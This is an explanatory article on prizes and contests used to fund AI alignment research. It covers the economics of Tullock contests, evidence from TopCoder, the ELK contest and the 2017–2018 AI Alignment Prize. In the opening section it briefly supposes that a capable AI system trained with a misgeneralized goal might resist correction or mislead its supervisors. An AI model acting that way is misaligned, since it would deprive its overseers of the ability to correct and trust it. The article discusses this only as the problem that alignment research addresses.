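# Research prizes in AI alignment: how contests have been used to draw students and academics to hard problems

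## What research prizes are and why alignment funders tried them

Research prizes in AI alignment are money that funders and research groups offer for work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Since 2017, donors, nonprofits and companies have offered prizes ranging from $500 for a minor essay award to $1 million for a research programme, and some funders have discussed a single award of about $1 billion. Grants, salaries and fellowships are the usual alternatives.

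### The alignment problem

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. An automatic procedure adjusts the system many times until its outputs score well on some measure. But a system can score well without having learned the goal its developers intended. A program that practises a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level may learn to run right instead of fetching the coin, and nobody will notice until someone moves the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It could matter a great deal in a system more capable than its supervisors, because such a system might resist correction or mislead them.

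Organisers and funders have defined the alignment problem differently. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced the AI Alignment Prize for work on future systems smarter than humans, and excluded research on the dangers of existing machine learning. The researcher Paul Christiano, who funded the prize, described his broad aim as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests" in *AI alignment topics*, a note on the work he wanted to pay for. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes systems of any strength, and defines alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control.

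### Kinds of prize and kinds of funding

An inducement prize is money promised for a result that does not yet exist, such as the British government's 1714 offer for a method of measuring longitude. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, is money or honour given for work already done, without a target announced beforehand. The economist Heidi Williams calls these "targeted" and "blue-sky" prizes in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the academic literature.

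Some alignment prizes fall between recognition prizes and incentive prizes. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) gave awards for finished research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. These were recognition prizes, but Harms hopes to make them regular, predictable and large, so that researchers will aim for them every year. An annual award of that kind would be an incentive to work on a whole topic rather than to reach a stated result. The research organisation Rethink Priorities came to a similar view in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a literature review commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. In the discussion below it, one of the reviewers wrote that recognition prizes suit a sponsor who wants to draw attention to a subject in general, and are probably less useful for a specific problem.

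Push funding is paid before the work, as a grant, salary or fellowship. Pull funding is paid afterwards and depends on the result, like a lawyer's fee under a no-win, no-fee agreement. All prizes are pull funding. Williams also counts patents as pull funding, because the inventor earns from them only once the invention exists.

Push funding is much larger than pull funding, in alignment as elsewhere. Williams cites a McKinsey estimate that the whole prize sector was worth $1 billion to $2 billion around 2009, after growing more than fifteenfold since 1970. American universities alone spent $55 billion on research in 2009. In alignment, UK AISI has announced 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025, and puts total support at £27 million. Gök, who reviewed the evidence on inducement prizes for the British innovation foundation Nesta, found a consensus that they complement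 other innovation funding under certain conditions but do not replace it.

Contests also differ in how the organisers pick a winner. In an expert-judged contest, a panel chooses by its own opinion. In a metric-judged contest, a measurable result wholly or largely decides the winner. Mowshowitz and Slepnev told entrants that they would judge "subjectively", with the final decision left to Christiano. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where Christiano works, has since started a metric-judged contest. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ask for an algorithm that takes the internal weights of a small, randomly generated neural network and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. The entry with the lowest mean squared error wins, subject to a limit on computation.

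Most contests combine objective tests with judges' opinions. The White-Box Estimation Challenge relies mainly on objective tests, but its later rounds will include an award for the organisers' favourite algorithmic idea. An earlier Alignment Research Center contest, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe, relied more on opinion. *Prizes for ELK proposals* left the awards to the judges' discretion, though it also listed the counterexamples that a proposal had to survive, which gave entrants something close to an objective test.

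Each method of judging has weaknesses. OscarD (2026) warns in *AI safety prizes* that entrants will exploit badly written technical criteria, and that judging by panel takes up experts' time and tempts entrants to guess what the judges like. Hilton and colleagues concede that contestants could cheat the tool that counts their computation, and trust them not to.

### Why prizes looked attractive between 2017 and 2022

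Very few people were working on alignment. In 2017 Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the subject being "under-studied" as a reason for their contest. In early autumn 2022, Rethink Priorities estimated the field's size while investigating whether to run a very large alignment prize. Its researcher took an existing count of technical AI safety researchers for each year and raised it by half to include non-technical work. The total was about 1,560 full-time years of work since 2000, an average of roughly 70 people at any one time. The researcher spent about 16 hours on the whole investigation and called the figure very rough. It also covers all of AI safety, which is a wider category than alignment.

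The field has grown since. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, now puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". The two estimates can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the earlier one adds up years of work and this one counts people, but together they indicate that the field was tiny in 2022 and is still small.

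Some individual problems had received even less attention. AI Alignment Awards, which ran contests on goal misgeneralization and on keeping AI systems from resisting shutdown, knew of only a handful of serious attempts at either. A field this young was also easier for outsiders to enter. The post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommended that contest partly because alignment was "an embryonic field" that one could think about without much prior study.

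Some funders may also have tried prizes because, by 2022, they appear to have had more money than people to give it to, though the evidence for this is indirect. Rethink Priorities reported that the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had raised the idea of a prize of about $1 billion, and that the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky was tentatively interested in spending about that much. A billion dollars would have been more than $300 for each hour of AI safety work in Rethink Priorities' estimate. Its investigation also listed researchers' time as a bottleneck, since any large contest would need questions from alignment researchers, who had little time to spare.

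None of this explains the earliest prizes. The 2017 contest began with $5,000 from Christiano and no organisation behind it. The abundance of funding also didn't last. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Rethink Priorities added a note to its investigation warning that the funding situation had changed significantly since it was written.

The better-supported reason is that funders did not know who would make progress. A funder awarding a grant has to choose a person or team in advance, but *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* points out that a funder offering an inducement prize need not decide who is best placed to reach the goal or how they should pursue it. OscarD adds that applicants often know things about their own prospects that they cannot prove to a grantmaker, and a prize lets them act on that knowledge. If the likely winner is obvious, the funder may as well pay that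 person at the start.

Alignment seemed to fit this description. Christiano expected to fund topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning or researchers with unusual backgrounds, and a grantmaker who relies on publications and references tends to miss such people. The Alignment Research Center thought many people could contribute to ELK because its staff had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies.

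But not knowing the path is only half of the standard case for a prize. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* cites a rule of thumb from the policy literature that prizes are most useful when the goal is clear and the way to it is not. In 2022 the goal was not clear either. Rethink Priorities found no consensus among alignment researchers on which questions mattered most, and noted that successful inducement prizes had often concerned engineering problems in which everyone could see when someone had won. It doubted that outsiders would put much work into a question if the only sign of success was that a few alignment researchers liked the answer. Organisers who went ahead had to choose between a loose request that a panel would judge and a narrow problem that might turn out to be minor.

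### The main programmes

The table lists the better-known programmes. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds, the last of which closed on 31 December 2018, according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement*. The sum shown for it is the $10,000 they had planned for the second round. Some organisers advertised a total pool and others the most that one entry could win, so the sums are not all comparable.

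| Year | Programme | Organiser | What the organiser asked for | Largest sum offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | AI Alignment Prize | Mowshowitz and Slepnev | Publicly posted work with new ideas about alignment | $10,000 in total for a round |
| 2022 | ELK contest | Alignment Research Center | A training strategy for ELK that survives every counterexample already published | $50,000 for one proposal |
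| 2022 | AI Safety Arguments Competition | Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Short arguments for taking the risks of AI seriously | $20,000 in total |
| 2022 | Inverse Scaling Prize | Ethan Perez and colleagues | Tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones | $250,000 in total |
| 2022–2023 | Goal Misgeneralization and Shutdown Problem contests | AI Alignment Awards | Proposals, sharper definitions or new examples for either problem | $100,000 for one submission |
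| 2026 | Interpretability prize | Martian, an AI company | Progress in understanding how language models write code | $1 million in total, part of it as grants |
| 2026 | White-Box Estimation Challenge | Alignment Research Center | The most accurate estimate of a random network's average output | At least $100,000 in total for the later rounds |
| 2026 | Corrigibility prizes | Harms | No set task; awards for existing work | More than $60,000, hoped for in December 2026 |

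### What organisers hope to get

Organisers say they run research prizes to solve a problem, find talented people, and make the field better known. AI Alignment Awards stated all three aims, hoping to make progress on its two problems, find people who could become AI safety researchers, and raise awareness of the problems. Most organisers put one aim first, and that choice affects the rules.

The White-Box Estimation Challenge puts solving the problem first, and contestants may use any method, including having a language model write the code. Hilton and colleagues contrast it with the Alignment Research Center's previous prizes, which they describe as either more pedagogical or less central to the group's research. The pedagogical one was the ELK contest. According to its announcement, a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so the Alignment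 Research Center was willing to pay for promising ideas that its own researchers had already considered.

A prize's main purpose can also be to find people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 in 2026 for short essays on AI in his *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, and said in the announcement that the point was to hire a research collaborator. AI Alignment Awards said its main target audience was people with no experience of alignment research. It did not expect newcomers to solve either problem in full, and it warned that most prizes would fall between $1,000 and $20,000, far below the advertised maximum.

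The publicity and recruitment aims of prizes overlap. In *Field Building Projects*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists competitions with workshops, fellowships and social events as ways to support a research community. It wants to expand that community by lowering barriers to entry. Rethink Priorities thought that a very large prize might add prestige to alignment and attract prominent mathematicians and philosophers, but that it could harm the field's reputation if the question was vague or the money looked frivolous.

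The aims can conflict, because established researchers are the most likely to solve a hard problem, but paying them does little to bring in anyone new. During the first contest, a professional alignment researcher asked whether it would be better to stand aside and encourage others. Mowshowitz and Slepnev replied that they did not want to exclude experts and asked the researcher to enter.

The aims also need different evidence. A solution can be checked soon after the deadline, at least where the problem has a clear test. Recruitment takes years to show, and a winner who later joins the field might have joined it anyway. Some entrants would also have written their papers without any contest. A funder can credit to the money only counterfactual work, meaning work that would not have been done without the prize. Williams treats comparing what happened with what would have happened without the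 prize as the central problem in judging any inducement prize, and found very few studies that had done this convincingly.

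## How a prize turns money into research effort

A funder who wants research that would not otherwise happen needs a rough idea of how much work a given sum will buy. Economists usually begin with a model that the American economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. A Tullock contest works like a raffle in which people earn tickets by working.

### The standard model

Suppose that n equally able people compete for one prize worth V. Each decides how much work to put in, and the model values that work at what the person could have earned elsewhere. An entrant's chance of winning equals their share of all the work done. If one entrant puts in x and the others together put in Y, that entrant expects to gain

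V · x/(x + Y) − x

Extra work raises the chance of winning, but by less and less. The entrant therefore stops at the point where one more dollar of work adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. Equal entrants all make the same choice, so Y is (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Solving it gives:

- work by each entrant: V(n − 1)/n²
- work by all entrants together: V(n − 1)/n
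- expected profit of each entrant: V/n²

The raffle rule fits some kinds of research quite well. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, reached the same formula for what they call trial-and-error projects, in which contestants run experiments with unpredictable results and the best single result wins. Every experiment is equally likely to be the best one, so a contestant who runs a tenth of the experiments has a one-in-ten chance of winning.

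With a prize of $20,000 and ten entrants, each entrant puts in work worth $1,800. Assuming their time is worth $50 an hour, that is 36 hours, or about a working week. The table shows the results for the same prize with other numbers of entrants.

| Entrants | Work by each | Hours each | Work by all | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5,000 | 100 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $1,800 | 36 | $18,000 | $200 |
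| 50 | $392 | 8 | $19,600 | $8 |
| 200 | $100 | 2 | $19,900 | $0.50 |

Beyond about ten entrants, total effort hardly grows because each entrant does less work as more people join. An organiser who needs a month's work from each entrant has to pay much more. If a winning entry takes 160 hours, worth $8,000, and ten people compete, the prize, V, must be about $89,000. That is eleven times the value of the winner's work, because it must also be large enough to motivate the nine people who will lose.

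These figures depend on how much the outcome is decided by effort rather than luck. In a common extension of the model, τ measures how precisely the organiser judges entries, and an entrant who puts in x wins with probability x^τ divided by the sum of everyone's x^τ. The raffle is the case τ = 1. If luck plays a larger part and τ is ½, each of the ten entrants puts in $900 instead of $1,800. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) proves that an entrant's expected gain falls as rivals join, whatever the value of τ. Once τ reaches 2, the entrants' total effort is, on average, worth as much as the prize, so their expected gain is zero.

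Terwiesch and Xu found a similar effect in what they call ideation projects, where contestants cannot tell what the sponsor will like. The less predictable the sponsor's taste, the less work contestants do. A contest judged by an unpredictable expert panel should therefore draw less work than a metric-judged contest with the same prize money. Organisers can reduce this difference by publishing detailed criteria, as the Alignment Research Center did with its list of counterexamples for ELK.

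The effect of a larger prize also depends on how the cost of time changes as people work more hours. In the classic model every hour costs the same, and *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that entrants' spending on effort is then the same share of the prize whether the prize is small or large, so doubling the prize doubles the work. But for a person with a job or a degree course, the tenth hour in a week usually costs more than the first. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) includes a version with rising costs, in which effort grows only with the square root of the prize. In that version, an organiser who got 36 hours from each entrant for $20,000 would need about $395,000 to get 160 hours, compared with about $89,000 in the classic model.

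### One prize or several

Most alignment contests have paid several winners, so treating the whole purse as one prize is a simplification. The error is small when the entrants are equally able. If the organiser splits the $20,000 into two prizes of $10,000, and awards the second by the same raffle among the nine people left, each entrant puts in about $1,690 instead of $1,800. The number of prizes matters more when entrants differ in ability.

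In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between first and second place. He proposed a ratio of three to one, but never stated the organiser's goal. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, answered the question for an organiser who wants to maximise total effort. In their model, contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', and the one who makes the greatest effort always wins. A single first prize draws the most total effort if each extra unit of effort is no harder for a contestant than the last. If each extra unit is harder than the last, several prizes may be better.

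Moldovanu and Sela (2000), a draft of the same paper, give the reasoning. A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the most able. A second prize makes the most able ease off, because they lose less by coming second. People of average ability work harder for it, because second place is the most they can hope for. When effort gets steeply harder the more someone does, the extra work from the middle group can outweigh the work lost at the top. Moldovanu and Sela compare a single prize to an exam in which the best student gets an A and everyone else fails, so most students would not bother to study.

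Terwiesch and Xu also recommend a single prize when all contestants have the same expertise. When expertise differs, they find that the best number of prizes depends on how it is distributed, since weaker contestants have little chance at first prize and may respond only to a lower one. Alignment contests tend to attract both beginners and professionals, most of them working in their spare time, so under this theory several prizes are probably better.

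An organiser can also tie the size of the prize to the quality of the winning entry. Terwiesch and Xu show that this can produce better solutions than fixing the sum in advance. The Alignment Research Center did something similar in its ELK contest, paying between $5,000 and $20,000 for successful proposals.

### Few entrants or many

Sponsors often cannot write an ordinary contract for research. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) considers a sponsor who cannot see how hard researchers work and cannot prove in court how good their results are. A tournament solves both problems, because the sponsor promises a fixed sum to whoever does best and has no reason to dispute the quality afterwards. But Taylor found that the sponsor should limit entry, since each researcher works less as the number of contestants grows. According to Terwiesch and Xu, the ideal number in some later models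 is as low as two.

Terwiesch and Xu find that a sponsor who cares only about the best entry can do better by letting anyone enter. More contestants make more attempts, and the best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few, even if each contestant works a little less. Open entry is always best for ideation and trial-and-error projects. For projects that depend on existing expertise, it is best if expertise varies so much that a larger field is likely to include a much stronger contestant. A sponsor who cares about the average entry should limit the field for all three kinds of project.

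Organisers of alignment prizes may want to solve a problem or to train people. If they want a problem solved, they need only one good answer and should usually let everyone in. Training people requires each entrant to spend enough time to learn something, and in the table above 200 entrants spend only two hours each, barely enough to read a long technical report. A large field may involve very little learning, even if it looks impressive in an announcement, and it costs more to judge.

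A contest open to anyone may still draw few entrants, because contestants have to read the rules, understand the problem and learn what others have tried before they can do anything useful. If that preparation time is worth F, people stop entering once the expected profit, V/n² for a prize of V and n entrants, falls below F. The number of entrants therefore can't exceed the square root of V/F. Terwiesch and Xu give this formula for trial-and-error projects. With a $20,000 prize and ten hours of preparation, worth $500, the limit is six entrants. Cutting the preparation to five hours raises the limit to eight with the same prize.

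A clear explanation of the problem may attract as many entrants as a larger prize. Terwiesch and Xu suggest that a sponsor who benefits from open entry might pay part of contestants' fixed costs, and should charge no entry fee if only the best solution matters. In a comment on OscarD's post about AI safety prizes, Austin, a reader who had helped run an essay competition, argued that supporters of prizes underestimate the work of attracting entrants. He thought organisers should approach possible entrants directly, give fast feedback and make it easier to take part.

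Terwiesch and Xu agree that a prize needs a clear goal. They consider highly complex problems with ill-defined parts unsuitable for a contest because such problems require coordination.

### A test on software contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested these ideas on contests run by TopCoder, a company that sets programming problems for a large online community. About once a week, contestants had 75 minutes to write programs for three problems. An automatic system tested the programs and gave more points to those finished sooner. TopCoder divided the several hundred people in each contest into virtual rooms of no more than 20, where they competed against each other for rank and sometimes for cash.

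Every room in a division received the same problems, but some rooms had fewer people, partly because registered contestants failed to turn up. This natural experiment let Boudreau and colleagues compare results on the same problem with different numbers of rivals, while adjusting for each contestant's past record. Their data cover 645 problems between 2001 and 2007. Counting each problem in each room as one contest gives 9,661 contests, almost all with 15 to 20 people.

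The study measured a problem's uncertainty by counting the fields of knowledge it drew on. One problem asked how far a stack of overlapping playing cards could reach over the edge of a table. It required a single standard piece of mathematics, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Another problem, which combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, asked for the probability that a basketball team would work the ball into position and score. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a program and 47 got it right.

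| Problems | Change in average score for each extra rival | Change in top score for each extra rival |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score across rooms was 283 points, so five extra rivals lowered it by about 8%. The estimated fall in a room's top score was 0.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Extra rivals lowered the top score on problems from a single field but raised it slightly, by 2.2 points, on problems that combined fields. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but Boudreau and colleagues do not report a separate test of whether the 2.2-point gain could be due to chance.

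Contestants could also attack each other's programs after time was up, and anyone whose program was successfully attacked lost all their points for that problem. More rivals could therefore have lowered scores without affecting anyone's effort. Boudreau and colleagues checked the scores from before the attacks and found almost the same fall as the number of rivals rose.

The study supports opening a contest to everyone when nobody knows which approach will work. Alignment problems are usually more uncertain than any of TopCoder's, which strengthens the case for open entry. But the evidence about effort is indirect, because everyone had the same 75 minutes and the study measured how well they performed, not how many hours they chose to work. In the Tullock model, going from 15 to 20 entrants cuts each person's effort by 24%, but the TopCoder data don't show whether contestants with months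 to work would cut their hours by that much. TopCoder's problems were also small, and professional designers had made sure that each had a solution, which no one can promise for ELK.

Only about a third of the TopCoder contests paid cash, and extra rivals lowered the average score just as much in the contests without cash prizes. Contestants also cared about their public rankings, which employers such as Google and Microsoft looked at. Boudreau and colleagues advise organisers to offer benefits that losers can share, such as learning, a signal to employers and membership of a community. They also suggest keeping the number of entrants secret until the end, so that a large number doesn't discourage anyone.

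### Who bears the risk

A prize sponsor pays only for success, so unsuccessful contestants bear the cost of their own work. In the example with ten entrants, nine each do $1,800 of unpaid work and one comes out $18,200 ahead. The average gain is only $200, which is poor compensation for a nine-in-ten chance of losing $1,800.

A prize contest is a worse bet for entrants with less wealth. Economists often model caution by assuming that people value money by its logarithm, so that losing a tenth of one's savings hurts equally whether they are large or small. On that assumption, putting in $1,800 of work is worthwhile only for someone with at least about $80,000. A student with $5,000 would do better to work less or stay out, even with the same chance of winning as anyone else. Even when anyone can enter, a prize therefore favours people with savings, a salary or a tolerant employer.

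The problem is worse for large prizes that require long projects. OscarD points out that innovators may struggle to pay for their own research on the chance of winning a prize later. Even those who can afford it may be more cautious than society would want. A funder who supports many projects can tolerate nine failures in ten, but few individuals can.

Entrants also risk the sponsor running out of money before it pays them. OscarD recommends setting up a prize through a reputable organisation that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. After the collapse of FTX in 2022, people in AI safety have good reason to ask about a sponsor's finances before starting a multi-year project.

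Dividing the prize money among several winners reduces the risk to contestants somewhat. Boudreau and colleagues, summarizing earlier theory, list risk aversion and unequal ability among contestants as conditions under which several prizes work best. Grants reduce the risk further, and OscarD suggests combining them with prizes, as Martian does in its interpretability prize.

Combining grants with a prize reduces the total work the money induces. Suppose the organiser takes $5,000 of the $20,000 and gives each of ten entrants a $500 grant. The remaining $15,000 prize induces $1,350 of work from each, so the total falls from $18,000 to $13,500. But a loser is now $850 out of pocket instead of $1,800. The trade makes sense if the grants bring in good researchers who would otherwise have stayed away. The organiser also has to choose who gets a grant, which funders often use prizes to avoid.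 Without that selection, people may sign up for the $500 and do very little.

### Duplicated work and secrecy

If ten entrants each work 36 hours on one problem, much of their combined 360 hours may go on the same ideas. If each entrant needs ten hours to discover that an obvious approach fails, 90 of the 360 hours are wasted, because a single team with a grant would have made the discovery only once.

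The case for large contests assumes that contestants rarely duplicate each other's work. In Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error model, no experiment repeats another, so ten experiments are worth the same whether one contestant runs them all or two share them. Boudreau and colleagues likewise expect more contestants to help if the newcomers bring independent approaches. But newcomers to a young field such as alignment learn from a small number of introductory texts, so their approaches may not be independent, and the hundredth entrant could add much less than the theory implies.

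Rivals could avoid some of the waste by telling each other what they had tried, but a prize gives them a reason not to. Suppose two equal contestants compete for a $20,000 prize, each with an expected profit of $5,000. One finds a method that halves her costs. If she keeps it to herself, she wins two times in three and her expected profit rises to about $8,900. If she publishes it, her rival's costs fall too, and her expected profit returns to $5,000, about $3,900 less than if she had kept the method secret. OscarD warns that prizes are a bad fit for areas that depend on people sharing early results, failed approaches and software.

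A prize for the first person to reach a goal encourages people to hurry. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* studies scientists who compete to publish first and must decide how long to develop a project. Waiting improves the work but increases the risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush those projects most and do them worst. The paper is about competition for scientific credit, but a prize for finishing first creates the same tradeoff. A contest with a fixed deadline avoids this tradeoff because entrants gain nothing by finishing early.

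To reduce duplication, OscarD proposes paying for partial results along the way, on condition that the winners publish what they found. He would also pay for promising failures, which researchers otherwise have little reason to write up. Both kinds of payment also reduce entrants' risk, since some money arrives before the end. However, the organiser has to judge more often and decide what counts as progress on an unsolved problem.

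### What the ELK contest paid for an hour of work

Few alignment contests have published anything about how long entrants worked, so there is little evidence to compare with the theory. The best available case is the ELK contest, in which the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, an average of about $1,390 per proposal. Payments varied widely. There were 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, so if each went to a different proposal, 141 proposals earned nothing.

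Holden Karnofsky, who had recommended the contest in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, later estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on it. If the average proposal took that long, the average winnings per proposal come to between $46 and $70 an hour. That is close to the $50 assumed in the examples above, and roughly what the Tullock model predicts for a crowded contest, where people put in work worth about as much as they expect to win.

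The agreement may be a coincidence. One person's hours are weak evidence about 197 proposals, and Karnofsky was an unusual contestant. He had little formal technical training, but he had talked at length about AI safety with Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, so he began with a better grasp of the organisers' thinking than most outsiders could have. His proposals would have won $15,000, which suggests his hours were more productive than the average entrant's. His estimate also covers more than one proposal, while the $1,390 figure is for one, so if he submitted two, the rate per hour doubles.

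He also wasn't working for the money, since he was not eligible for a prize. He wanted to understand the problem, and much of the time felt like leisure. He did some of his thinking on walks. Valuing those hours at $50 each would overstate what he gave up. Other entrants may have felt the same way, and if so, the prize money bought less of the work than the calculation suggests.

The ELK contest also differed from a Tullock contest, so the comparison is rough. The Alignment Research Center offered a sum for each good proposal instead of a single prize, so a new entrant did not directly reduce anyone else's chance of being paid. Rivals should therefore discourage effort less than they do in the model.

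The count of proposals also leaves out people who studied the problem and submitted nothing. Karnofsky spent most of his first 10 to 15 hours reading the report and looking for counterexamples. By then he did not think he was clearly on course for a prize, but he felt he understood the problem and why it was hard. If he had stopped there, he would not have appeared in any statistic from the contest, although the Alignment Research Center had set it up largely to help people reach that point.

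## Prizes for essays and recent work

The simplest alignment contests have asked people to submit recent writing and paid for the best of it. The AI Alignment Prize worked this way for a little over a year. When it closed, organisers and readers argued in public about why people had stopped entering. In 2022 and 2023, two large philanthropic funders tried a variation, offering money for essays that might change their views about AI.

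### The AI Alignment Prize, round by round

Christiano, Mowshowitz and Slepnev opened the first round on 3 November 2017 with $5,000 in prize money. By the end of December they had received over 40 entries, and they tripled the prize money to $15,000. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, won the first prize of $5,000 for *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which classifies the ways a system can fail by optimising a proxy instead of the real goal. Five others won $2,000 each. The judges did not have to agree with an entry to reward it. For example, they were not fans of John Maxwell's overall proposal, but they found the philosophical ideas that came with it intriguing.

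The second round ran from 15 January to 1 April 2018 and attracted 37 entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev again paid out more than they had planned, $15,000 instead of $10,000. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won $5,000 for a 67-page paper on how systems that learn from rewards can become misaligned. Garrabrant won $4,000, Stuart Armstrong $3,000, Vanessa Kosoy $2,000 and Alex Zhu $1,000.

Only 12 people entered the third round. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave $7,500 of the $10,000 to Kosoy for *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, which explains the problems she works on and why she chose them. The other $2,500 went to Alexander Turner, then a student, for work on limiting an AI system's side effects.

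The fourth round was the longest and drew the fewest entries. Turner won $7,500 for another paper on side effects, and Garrabrant and Abram Demski won $7,500 for *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai received $2,500 each. Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced these awards in January 2019 and closed the prize at the same time, because participation had slowed from round to round.

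| Round | Entry period | Entries | Entries per month | Prizes | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November – 31 December 2017 | Over 40 | Over 20 | 6 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| 2 | 15 January – 1 April 2018 | 37 | 15 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 15 April – 30 June 2018 | 12 | 5 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 15 July – 31 December 2018 | 10 | 2 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

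*2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a summary on LessWrong, where the organisers posted their results, gives the total as $50,000, but the four payouts it lists add up to $60,000.

Kosoy won in each of the first three rounds, and Garrabrant won in three of the four. Their entries, including the one Garrabrant wrote with Demski, earned $28,000 of the $60,000. The organisers listed three winners in the first two rounds as unaffiliated, and those three shared $5,000 out of $30,000.

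Slepnev emailed feedback to many of the losing entrants, and the organisers published a summary of the typical comments. When a reader asked for links to all the first-round entries, the organisers refused because they thought much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners.

### Why entries fell

Slepnev thought the prize offered too little money and too little prestige. He did not believe anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and he expected that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. He considered prestige a stronger incentive, but thought that fewer entries would make the prize less prestigious, which would reduce entries further.

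The prize had some standing among alignment researchers. MIRI listed its winners in its newsletter, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley posted a notice when its former intern Turner won (CHAI, 2019). Everitt wrote that the recognition mattered more to him than the money. But these people and groups already worked on alignment, and a win would have meant much less to a mathematician whose department had never heard of the contest.

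A commenter pointed out that a small prize could explain why participation was low, but not why it fell. The prize money did not shrink much, and the payout per entry rose more than fivefold between the first round and the last. Another argument against closing was that each entrant's chance of winning improves as the field gets smaller, so the number of entries should settle above zero, as the contest model in the previous section also implies. With only four rounds, nobody could tell whether ten or twelve entries was that level. Entrants also could not see that their odds had improved when deciding whether to take part, because the organisers announced the number of entries only after each deadline.

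Slepnev also blamed the loss of novelty. One commenter agreed, concluding that the first two rounds had been unusually successful and had made everyone expect too much. On that view, the last two rounds were a reasonable result for the money and prestige on offer. A stock of unfinished drafts may have contributed to the early success. Garrabrant's winning post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth written. A new contest can prompt people to finish such drafts, but those drafts are then no longer available for later rounds.

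Some newcomers may have given up after seeing who won. The last round drew about 30 fewer entries than the first. One commenter suggested that those entries had come from people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research, and who then decided they could not match the winners' polish, as the commenter had felt in the second round. Another thought that having to compete with professionals who already had funding put people off. The timing partly fits, since the largest fall came right after Everitt and Hutter's paper won first prize. However, a professional had also won the first round, and the next round drew 37 entries.

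The organisers announced only one round ahead, so entrants could not be sure the contest would last. A commenter argued that people will not spend six months developing an idea unless they are confident that somebody will still be paying for such ideas at the end. The commenter wanted organisers to commit to running a prize for a substantial period, though this would be expensive "in terms of both money and trust". At least two people had been planning to enter later. One had missed the fourth deadline and was looking forward to the next round, and the other was a doctoral student who expected to have more worth writing up later in the degree.

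These explanations could all be true. Turner suggested surveying the entrants, but the organisers did not. Mowshowitz promised that within a month he would write up what he had learned. Readers sent him several reminders, and one later searched his posts for the write-up and could not find it.

Slepnev, who proposed stopping, said his main reason was that it was not fun to work on a project that wasn't growing, and he had no good ideas for changing that. The decision was not based on a calculation of value for money. LessWrong also lists the organisers' time as a bottleneck, which a donor's money would not have relieved.

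Readers proposed several alternatives. One suggested holding the contest every two years, so that more good work would accumulate between rounds. Another suggested splitting it into a conventional award, to raise the field's prestige, and a fund that would pay at any time for work above a certain standard, minus any salary or grants the author had already received for it. The fund would direct money to people without other support, but the organisers would have to investigate each author's finances.

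By the end of the discussion, Slepnev doubted that beginners should compete. He thought they needed gradual rewards instead of a single high-stakes chance, and suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Others proposed paying mentors whose students won. A commenter replied that experienced researchers were the field's scarcest resource, and that paying them to mentor would leave them less time for research and evaluating grants.

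OscarD has since suggested best-paper awards for alignment at major machine learning conferences. These would draw on the prestige of an established institution, which Slepnev could not do. But OscarD doubts that judging them would be the best use of experts' time.

### Whether the prize caused new work

In the discussion below the fourth-round results, Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably not have written her research agenda, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but an agenda seemed suitable for this contest. Looking back, she thought writing it had been the right decision regardless of the prize.

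Garrabrant also said that he would probably not have finished *Goodhart Taxonomy* without the prize, and that finishing it got him writing in public. Another researcher then worked with him to turn the post into a formal paper and entered it in the second round.

These are two of the prize's best results, and the winners credited the contest. Both worked with MIRI and already had the ideas, so the prize didn't add a new researcher in either case. It seems to have persuaded the winners to write up their thinking sooner and for a general reader, which was useful in a small field where many ideas circulated only in conversation.

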